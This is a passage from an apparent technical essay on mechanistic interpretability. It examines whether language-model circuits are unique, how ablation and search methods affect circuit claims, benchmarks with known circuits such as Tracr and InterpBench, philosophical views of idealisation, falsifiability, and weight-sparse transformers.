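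The figure of 85 overstates the number of ideal circuits, because the paper required only that a circuit give the right answers. Adding an idle connection to a perfect circuit produces another perfect circuit, so many of the 85 may differ only in their idle connections. The competing interpretations are a more serious problem, because they attribute different computations to the same neurons.

Tiny networks that do only one thing may also be more ambiguous than language models, which have to do far more with their components. When the experiment trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. But size alone doesn't seem to remove the ambiguity. The same search found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

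### Different circuits in GPT-2

No one can list all the circuits in a language model, but a search can look for alternatives. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* uses gradient descent to choose edges, then repeats the search with a penalty for choosing the same ones:

$$\text{total penalty} = W + a\,S + b\,R + c\,O.$$

Here $W$ penalises wrong answers, $S$ extra edges, $R$ ability left in the rest of the model, and $O$ overlap with earlier circuits. The weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ determine how much $S$, $R$ and $O$ count.

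In the task with Mary and John, this produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each always ranked the right name higher, even with every other edge set to zero. With either circuit removed, the model was right about 46% of the time, close to guessing. The two circuits share 96 edges, or 4.1% of their distinct edges. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, less than half as many, though the paper calls the overlap close to chance.

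Twenty searches with the overlap penalty produced circuits averaging 929 edges. Only 11 edges were in all of them, but those 11 alone gave the right answer more than 90% of the time. The circuits therefore share an important part, and most of their differences lie in edges that add little accuracy. The paper instead takes the small overlap as evidence against a common core.

The paper then reduced the 11 edges to three, which still reached 86.7%. They form a single path from the input through the first MLP to an attention head in layer 10 and on to the output. This circuit may not work the way the model does. It keeps only the edge into the head's value, so nothing determines where the head attends and it reads every position equally. If the paper numbers heads in the usual way, this is one of the two heads that Wang and colleagues found to lower the score of the right name. A head that lowers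 the score of every name it reads would lower John's twice and Mary's once, which would be enough to favour Mary. In the full model, other components direct that head's attention, so its normal role is probably different.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* also argues that none of the three edges is indispensable. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. When the search had to avoid all three, its circuits averaged 52.3%. The search found good circuits without them only when the experiment separated the sentences by the order of the names. That separation makes the task much easier, because the answer is always the first name in the template where the sentence introduces Mary before John and John gives the drink, and always the second name in the other template. A circuit could succeed on either template alone without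 detecting which name occurs twice.

Backup heads respond when other components fail, whereas the paper claims its alternative circuits are all active in normal operation. Its experiments show that each circuit can do the task alone, but not that the whole model relies on all of them. A search by gradient descent can also assemble a circuit that the model doesn't use. Conmy and colleagues found that a similar method could partly fit a network with scrambled weights.

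A counting argument gives a reason to expect such alternatives. Suppose 30 edges each add between 0 and 1 to the logit difference. These edges have about a billion subsets, and each subset's total lies between 0 and 30. If we divide that range into 3,000 intervals of width 0.01, at least one must contain the totals of more than 350,000 subsets. Differences this small rarely change which name the model ranks higher. The paper proves a more general result for a simplified transformer whose edges have roughly linear effects. The proof shows that several accurate circuits exist, but not that the model uses them all.

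### Subsets that change the answer

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested small groups of neurons in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. For one prompt, about who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, the right answer is Scar and the intermediate step is Simba. Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question whose answer is Simba. Replacements like this made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases across all prompts and models.

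Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. In 17 of the 28 cases, Yavuz found at least two subsets that shared no neurons and each changed the answer. Such pairs were more common when the model was less confident, appearing in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer led by less than 4 logits and in 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the data, so this comparison is exploratory.

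Simple arithmetic could explain much of the pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons reduces the right answer's lead by 1 logit. If the lead is 5 logits, any six neurons reverse it, so the 12 split into two separate groups that each work. If the lead is 7 logits, reversing it takes eight neurons, and any two groups of eight share at least four. Each neuron has the same effect in both cases, so whether separate groups exist depends only on the size of the lead.

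This is a small single-author preprint with at most 11 prompts per model. The experiment shows which neurons can change an answer, but it doesn't show which circuit can produce the answer alone. The subsets are minimal only among the 12 neurons that Yavuz selected, and other neurons might work as well.

### Phantom specialisation

Two circuits with different edges may still carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this with a copying task in which a model must continue a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" with "D". The experiment used tokens from four frequency bands, plus a mixture, and repeated the circuit search on three samples of each. Across five Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, this gave 75 circuits.

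In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared an average of 38.5% of their combined edges, compared with 36.6% for two circuits from different bands. The gap is small but statistically reliable. The edge comparison alone could suggest that the model has partly separate mechanisms for rare and common tokens.

The paper calls this "phantom specialisation" because tests of behaviour don't support that conclusion. Edges found for only one band helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much as they helped their own. Another test replaced the model's internal signal on one sentence with its signal from another, to see whether the answer followed the replacement. In all but the smallest model, the answer did so at least 94% of the time, and whether the sentences came from the same band made almost no difference.

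A finding of no difference is only useful if the test could have detected one, so the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determined whether the model had to copy from the prompt or recall an answer from a memorised table. In six models, ablation confirmed that the rules relied on different components. Circuits for the two rules shared only 21% of their edges, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can detect clearly separate mechanisms, though it might miss subtler differences, such as those between individual features inside a component.

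Transfer between the bands wasn't perfect either. In the largest model, circuits for rarer tokens were right 92.1% of the time on common ones, but circuits for common tokens were right only 71.7% of the time on rarer ones. The paper attributes this difference to the larger size of the circuits for rarer tokens. This result would probably count as one-way transfer by Rai and colleagues' criterion, so some of their 86 one-way pairs may not reflect different mechanisms.

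### Was uniqueness part of the claim?

Defenders of the circuit hypothesis can correctly reply that it never required a unique circuit, since the formal claim is only that at least one exists. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* discusses a pragmatic version of this reply, in which an explanation only has to help us predict or control the model.

The reply defends the hypothesis, but it doesn't justify uses of circuits that depend on a task having only one circuit. An engineer who monitors one circuit for signs of a behaviour could miss the behaviour if the model can produce it another way. Benchmarks that grade a search by how well it recovers a reference circuit also assume one correct answer.

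Localisation also limits how different two ideal circuits can be. If two circuits for the same task share no edges, normally neither is localised, as the example of two separate greater-than paths showed. Ideal circuits for the same task should therefore overlap.

The two large circuits in GPT-2 fit this pattern. Removing either one reduced the model to guessing, even though more than 90% of the other circuit's edges remained. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to both circuits, or the other edges interfere once one circuit is removed.

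### A class of circuits

Another reply is that "the circuit" refers to a class of equivalent circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* suggests that search algorithms sample from such a class. For this to be a definite claim, researchers have to define "equivalent", and similarity of scores isn't enough. If circuits are equivalent whenever their scores differ by at most 0.1, a circuit that scores 0.68 is equivalent to one that scores 0.60 and to one that scores 0.76, but those two aren't equivalent to each other, so the rule doesn't divide circuits into classes. Researchers could instead include every circuit that passes a particular test, but the class would then depend on the dataset and the ablation.

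A class is more informative if we know what its members have in common. In the largest Pythia model, the edges found under all five conditions kept only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy, but those found under at least three performed almost as well as the full circuits. This can happen when edges are interchangeable. Suppose each search keeps one of two such edges at random. After five searches, one edge must have appeared at least three times, so a majority vote keeps it. The chance that either edge appeared all five times is 1 in 16, so requiring complete agreement usually removes both. With three or more interchangeable edges, a majority vote can fail too.

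The circuits were more consistent at the level of heads. In the same model, all 25 heads with the attention pattern expected for copying appeared in the circuit for every condition. A claim about which heads do the copying is therefore safer than a claim about exactly which edges connect them. In this case, the idea of a class works well because we can name heads that all the circuits share.

### Stricter criteria

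Tests that exclude more of the candidates could also help, as an experiment in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* suggests. The experiment ran Edge Pruning, a search method, several times on the task with Mary and John. When the method optimised only the choice of name, the circuits had an average of 320 edges, of which 35 (about 11%) were common to all runs. When it had to match the model's full output distribution, they had an average of 499 edges, of which 226 (about 45%) were common to all runs.

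That still leaves several circuits. The stricter test evaluates a different claim, because some of the extra shared edges may have little to do with choosing between the two names.

We could also choose the smallest circuit, but several circuits can tie for smallest. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* also questions whether we should reject a completely different explanation just because it uses one more node. It suggests that an explanation should account for every part of the network and give a causal reason for leaving parts out. This would exclude circuits that work only because we have switched off the rest of the model, as the three-edge circuit may do.

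Even so, the paper accepts that evidence may never single out one explanation. It compares this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but make identical predictions. The comparison only partly fits circuits. Two different sets of edges can each be sufficient, so there may be no need to choose between them. But if someone claims that the model depends on one of the sets in normal operation, cutting edges in the full model can provide evidence against that claim.

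### "A circuit" instead of "the circuit"

The circuit hypothesis should therefore be that, for a given model, task, ablation, tolerance and size limit, at least one circuit has preservation, localisation and minimality. Finding more than one doesn't refute the hypothesis.

For a task that covers several mechanisms, we can state a version that allows a separate circuit for each group of examples:

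$$\exists\, D_1, \ldots, D_m \;\; \forall j \;\; \exists\, C_j \;\text{ with }\; |\mathcal{E}_{C_j}| \le k :\quad \mathrm{Ideal}(C_j, D_j),$$

where the groups $D_1, \ldots, D_m$ together make up the dataset. The number of groups $m$ has to be fixed in advance and much smaller than the number of examples, since otherwise each example could have its own circuit. If $m = 1$, this is the original claim.

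A researcher who presents a circuit for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small should report how often each edge reappears when the search is repeated and whether the circuit also works on other wordings of the task. A claim that it is the only such circuit would need separate evidence.

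## What a mismatch between ideal and real circuits shows

Each of the four circuits from trained models failed at least one of the strict tests. The tests could be flawed, researchers could have proposed the wrong edges, or the circuit hypothesis could be false. Shi and colleagues use the failures mainly to grade circuits and suggest improvements. They call passing any strict test "a notable achievement" and conclude that real circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from random. They don't say what result would lead them to reject the hypothesis. We can't draw conclusions about a model from a failure until we know that the tests work.

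### Models with a known circuit

We can check a test by running it on a model whose circuit we already know. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced the compiler that produced the two compiled models. The compiler takes a program written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Some operations act on each position separately, as an MLP does, while others select positions and average their values, as an attention head does.

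The program behind Tracr-P has two steps. Given the input "xacx", it first marks every "x", which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. Each position then averages the marks up to and including its own, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The compiler turns the marking step into an MLP and the averaging step into an attention head. The model has two layers, each with a head and an MLP, leaving one head and one MLP unused. The compiler stores each of the program's variables in its own part of the residual stream.

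Shi and colleagues cite the compiled circuits' success as support for their tests, but only the minimality test had anything to measure. A good check would also include circuits that should fail, such as the Tracr-P circuit without its marking step or with an extra path through the idle head. Lindner and colleagues call evaluation on compiled models "a minimum bar".

Compiled models are also unusually tidy, with mostly zero weights and no superposition. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They trained the compression to reproduce the original model's final output and the output of every layer. Tracr-P still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14.

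A compressed model for sorting numbers was nearly always right, but the similarity between its layer outputs and the original's averaged only about 0.8, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to one variable, the position each number should move to. The program gives every possible position its own dimension, while the compressed model seems to represent the position as a single number. They call this both a setback, because the program no longer describes the model exactly, and an opportunity to learn how networks tend to represent things. They could learn from this mismatch, which accuracy alone would not have revealed, because they knew what every layer was supposed to contain.

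### Training a known circuit into a model

For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers to implement circuits chosen in advance, 85 from Tracr programs and one from a simplified version of the Mary and John circuit. They started from interchange intervention training, which assigns each step of the program to a part of the transformer. This method uses the parallel swaps of causal abstraction as a training goal, so that the transformer learns to respond to each swap as the program does.

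The basic method allows components with no role in the program to affect the output. Suppose the program computes $3x + 2$, and the transformer adds up the outputs of three components. The component assigned to the program outputs $3x + 2$, and the other two output $x$ and $-x$. The total is always right, and replacing the assigned component's output with its output for a different input has exactly the effect it should have under the program. But the other two components are still active. If $x$ is 4, the total is 14, but replacing the output of the component that computes $x$ with its output for $x = 10$ changes the total to 20.

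Gupta and colleagues therefore added a penalty for any change in the output when they swap the signal of a component outside the circuit:

$$\sum_{b,\,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\ \mathrm{IntInv}(M, b, s, V)\big).$$

Here $y_b$ is the right answer for input $b$, and $\mathrm{IntInv}$ is the output of model $M$ on $b$ when component $V$ carries its signal from input $s$. Some components outside the circuit still had large effects under the basic method, but they had almost none with the penalty.

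Even these circuits depend on the ablation method. Under mean ablation, only the components in the circuit mattered, but under zero ablation, others did too. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the circuits may not be entirely correct, or that zero ablation is unreliable. This can happen because the penalty doesn't stop a component outside the circuit from adding the same constant on every input, and zero ablation removes that constant.

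The models are more realistic than compiled ones, with weights distributed much like those of normally trained networks. They also make it easier to compare search methods. In 16 of them, the automated search by Conmy and colleagues recovered the circuit significantly better than subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004). In an earlier comparison, mostly on circuits that researchers had found by hand, neither method was clearly better.

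The models are still too simple to stand in for language models. Each does only one task. The Mary and John model has a chain of three steps, each assigned to a whole layer. It lacks the backup heads and the heads that lower the right name's score, which complicate the real circuit, so it can't be used to check whether a test works when they are present. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method which fails on InterpBench will not give faithful results on the most advanced models. But they also found that the gradients in their models were very small, possibly because of the training, and that this may have put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. A method could therefore fail for a reason that doesn't apply to ordinary models.

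The penalty also trains the models for localisation. InterpBench shows that gradient descent can produce a nearly ideal circuit when researchers train for one. The circuit hypothesis is that ordinary training does so too.

### From a failed test to its cause

When a circuit fails a sound test, there are several possible explanations. Shi and colleagues mention three: the circuit may be too small a part of the model to match it, it may contain surplus edges, or the ablation may have distorted the result. Other researchers have studied redundancy and mixed tasks, which are two more possible explanations. The table goes beyond Shi and colleagues by pairing each pattern of failure with an experiment that could identify the cause.

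| Result | Possible causes | Experiment that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit scores lower than the model | missing parts that help, or an ablation that adds wrong information | Change the replacement signals. If the gap remains, add edges and test them on new sentences |
| The circuit scores higher than the model | missing parts that oppose the answer, or an ablation artefact | Change the replacement signals, then restore the opposing parts |
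| The averages match, but single sentences don't | a mixed task, or missing parts whose effects cancel | Find a circuit for each group of sentences and test it on the other groups |
| The rest of the model still does part of the task | redundancy, or missing parts of the same mechanism | Search the rest for edges that can do the task alone |
| Removing an edge changes nothing | a surplus edge, or redundancy within the circuit | Ablate the parts that the edge might back up, then remove it again |
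| Removing the circuit does more harm than removing everything | an ablation artefact | Repeat with means or optimal constants |

It makes sense to vary the ablation first, since this takes little work and an unsuitable ablation can produce almost any pattern in the table. The causes can also occur together. A circuit might lack one head, contain twenty surplus edges and cover two kinds of sentence, and fixing one problem could expose another.

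### The indirect-object circuit as a case

The indirect-object circuit usually scored lower than GPT-2 small in the equivalence test, which suggests that the circuit is missing parts. But it scored higher than the model when Miller and colleagues ablated edges by replacing their activations with means. Although the two tests differed in other ways too, the reversal shows that we need to know how much of a shortfall comes from the ablation before we add edges to fix it.

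The circuit's scores also depended on the order of the names, so the model may handle the two orders differently. The next step would be to search for a circuit in each order separately. Within one order, position alone is enough to find the answer, so a circuit found this way should count as a separate mechanism only if it also handles sentences that can't be solved by position.

To test localisation, researchers could compare the model without the circuit to a fully ablated model, which would show whether any of the ability remains. If some does, searching outside the circuit could reveal whether a second complete path produces it.

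To find out whether the removable 20% of edges are surplus or backups, we could ablate the three name movers and then remove the edges again. Edges that matter only after the ablation are backups, and a trimmed circuit would wrongly leave them out.

Wang and colleagues had earlier found the backup heads in the same circuit because removing the name movers did far less damage than expected. That failed prediction led to a specific claim about the model, which held up when later experiments compared the backups with random heads on new data. The failures that Shi and colleagues report show that the circuit is imperfect, but they have not yet led to a comparable finding or shown which account of the model should replace it.

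### What philosophers say about idealisation

Scientists often use descriptions that they know to be false. The textbook law for a pendulum of length $L$ says that a swing takes the same time however wide it is. Real swings shrink because of friction, and wide ones take slightly longer. Ernan McMullin, in *Galilean Idealization* (1985), defended such simplifications on the ground that scientists can later remove them. For a swing of up to $\theta$ radians on each side, the corrected time is approximately

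$$T \approx 2\pi\sqrt{\frac{L}{g}}\left(1 + \frac{\theta^2}{16}\right),$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At 0.4 radians, or about 23 degrees, the correction is 1%. The correction follows from the same theory as the simple law, and it works for every pendulum. If each pendulum needed its own unexplained adjustment, the mismatch would suggest that the theory was wrong.

A circuit claim makes a similar simplification by treating the rest of the model as idle. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* describes Elgin and Sober's test for such assumptions, which is that replacing the false assumption with the truth should barely change the predictions. For a circuit, this means restoring the rest of the model, as a preservation test does. Restoring it for the indirect-object circuit raises the average logit difference from 3.10 to 3.56. Whether that change is small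 depends on what we want to explain.

Removing an idealisation sometimes takes more than adding a correction. *Deidealization*, which discusses economic models, questions whether scientists can just reverse their simplifications. The same doubt applies to a network with backups, where we can't recover the model's behaviour by measuring each omitted edge separately and adding up the effects.

William Wimsatt, in *False Models as Means to Truer Theories* (1987), argued that a false model is useful if we can tell which of its assumptions causes its errors. In one of his examples, from genetics, Haldane's model assumed that chromosomes exchange pieces at points that don't influence each other. In reality, one exchange makes another nearby less likely. Geneticists can measure this effect from the gap between the model and the data because the model isolates a single assumption. A failed circuit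 test is less helpful on its own because it can have any of several causes, so it needs a follow-up experiment.

In *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), Michael Weisberg distinguished simplifications that scientists plan to remove from those they intend to keep. A minimalist model keeps its simplifications and includes only the causes that matter most. A third approach uses several incompatible models for different purposes. If a circuit is a minimalist model, a small gap in preservation is acceptable, but many surplus edges are a defect. If researchers keep several circuits for different purposes, the circuits can be incompatible, but each has to work for its own purpose.

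*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that researchers should treat the faithfulness of explanations of language models as a matter of degree, because requiring perfect faithfulness would rule out nearly every explanation. The graded tests that compare circuits with random ones fit this view. But such a test can't refute anything unless it sets a passing score, since a circuit that scores poorly is still faithful to some degree.

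Researchers can't build a pendulum without friction, but with access to a model's weights they can ablate everything outside a circuit and run what remains. This lets them observe the idealised case directly, at least under a given ablation, so they have less excuse for leaving a gap unexplained.

### If every failure is informative, what could refute the hypothesis?

A critic could object that this makes the circuit hypothesis impossible to refute. A defender can explain a low score by saying the circuit lacks helpful parts, and a high score by saying it lacks opposing ones. If the rest of the model can do the task without the circuit, the defender can say there are backups. The defender can also remove surplus edges, split a task that is hard to explain, or say that an unfavourable result under one ablation answers a different question. Each reply is reasonable and sometimes true, but together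 they let the defender keep adjusting the circuit, the task and the ablation until the circuit passes. In the worst case, the circuit grows to include most of the model, which preserves the behaviour trivially.

This objection is serious, and it arises from how the hypothesis is worded. "Small" has no fixed meaning, and showing that one candidate circuit fails doesn't disprove the claim that some circuit exists. Barez and colleagues report that several recent papers call for interpretability claims that are falsifiable and reproducible.

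Part of the answer is that a result can be informative and still count against the hypothesis. If $H$ is the claim that a task has a nearly ideal circuit, probability theory requires

$$P(H) = P(H \mid \text{pass})\,P(\text{pass}) + P(H \mid \text{fail})\,P(\text{fail}).$$

The probability of $H$ before the test is a weighted average of its probabilities after a pass and after a fail, so if a pass would raise it, a fail must lower it. Suppose the probability of $H$ starts at 50%, and a researcher's best candidate would pass 60% of the time if $H$ is true and 20% of the time if it is false. A pass then raises the probability to 75%, and a fail lowers it to 33%. Three independent failures would lower it to 11%. A defender of $H$ who cites a pass as support can't treat a failure as neutral, even if the failure also shows how to improve the circuit.

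### Results that would count against it

Testing the circuit hypothesis also requires saying in advance which results would count against it. Shi and colleagues do not list any, but their framework and the experiments that followed suggest several.

Faithfulness may rise only in proportion to a circuit's size. If every edge contributes equally and the contributions add up, the best circuit with a share $k$ of the edges recovers a share $k$ of the performance. Recovering 85% of the performance then takes 85% of the edges, so no search method could find a small circuit that does it.

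A curve that rises faster than this isn't enough to support the hypothesis. Suppose the contributions are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. The best circuit then recovers $2k - k^2$. The top 10% of edges recover 19%, and recovering 85% takes 61% of the edges. Some edges matter much more than others in this model, but few people would say that a small subnetwork does the task. The animacy circuits, which reached 85% with 2% to 13% of the edges, are clearly different from both cases. To make this a proper test, researchers have to fix the size limit before the search.

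Researchers also need to show that their search could have found a small circuit, because a poor search gives a slowly rising curve in any model. They can test the search method on models with known circuits, such as those in InterpBench. If it recovers those circuits but finds no small circuit for a task in a language model, the failure is stronger evidence that none exists. It would still not be proof, because language models are harder to search.

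Repairs that never work on new data would also count against the hypothesis. Suppose a circuit scores too low, and a researcher adds 20 edges that close the gap on the sentences used to choose them. The repaired circuit should do better on new sentences than the original circuit with 20 random edges added. If repairs keep failing this comparison across several tasks, the added edges probably fit quirks of the sentences used to choose them. Adding the backup heads passes this comparison, so it counts as a discovery rather than a way to excuse a low score.

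The same applies to splitting a task into groups of sentences, each with its own circuit. If a few groups each have a small circuit, and new sentences fit those groups, the model probably has a few mechanisms for the task. If doubling the number of sentences roughly doubles the number of circuits needed, the circuits only list what the model does on each sentence.

None of these results would rule out circuits of every kind, because someone could still try a graph made of neurons or features instead of attention heads and MLPs. That would be legitimate, but it would replace the old claim with a new one, which needs its own size limit and tests.

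### Training models to have small circuits

Another response to the mismatch is to change the models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights are zero. A neuron in an ordinary model connects to everything in the adjacent layers, so the model can easily spread a concept over many neurons. That becomes difficult if each neuron has only a few connections. After every training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero, which left about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in their sparsest models.

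The models learned to write Python code. Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 simple choices between two continuations, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. The nodes in their graph are individual neurons and channels, and every nonzero weight between two nodes is an edge, so the graph is much finer than one made of heads and MLPs. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that reached a target loss, replacing the activation of every other node with its average.

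At the same loss, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model of similar ability. Part of this difference may come from how Gao and colleagues count edges. Their method removes nodes but not single edges, so in a dense model every pair of connected nodes adds an edge, even if the weight between them is negligible. Removing edges directly, which they say would be better, might give a smaller ratio.

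The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early MLP produces one signal that marks where a quotation mark is and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The four main components have 41 edges in total, so even here most connections are used for something other than this task.

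Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text and checks whether the average is above a threshold. From this, Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one. For example, if a nested list has two open brackets and the threshold is 0.1, the average is high enough after 10 tokens, at 0.2, but too low after 40, at 0.05. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Unmatched brackets in a comment caused the opposite mistake. This is stronger evidence than a good score on the original task, because the prediction concerned behaviour that nobody had used to find the circuit.

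These circuits come closer to the ideal, but the published evidence doesn't show that they reach it. Ablating a circuit's nodes severely damaged the model's performance, which supports localisation in a loose sense. However, the search targeted a fixed task loss instead of a match with the full model, and it rescaled the final logits to help the circuit reach that loss. It also left in some nodes with almost no effect. Gao and colleagues removed these by hand when they studied three circuits closely, which took about a day per circuit. They say that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing.

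A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of the same ability, both to train and to run, partly because graphics processors are designed for dense matrices. Gao and colleagues had trouble scaling sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits understandable, and they don't expect these models to match the most capable ones.

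The approach shows that a language model can have small, readable circuits, but not that ordinary models do. To connect sparse models to ordinary ones, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its internal signals into those of an ordinary, dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second example, about when a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. They describe these results as preliminary and accept that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". If so, the gap between ideal and real circuits would reflect how the models work, and better searches would not close it.

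*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looks at even smaller parts, testing whether a person can explain what a single weight does. It examined the sparse coding model from Gao and colleagues, a matched pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had an explanation that passed the paper's checks, far more than in the dense models. The paper also notes that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. Explaining a weight therefore doesn't by itself explain how the model performs a task, and a circuit for one task may still share most of its parts with circuits for others.
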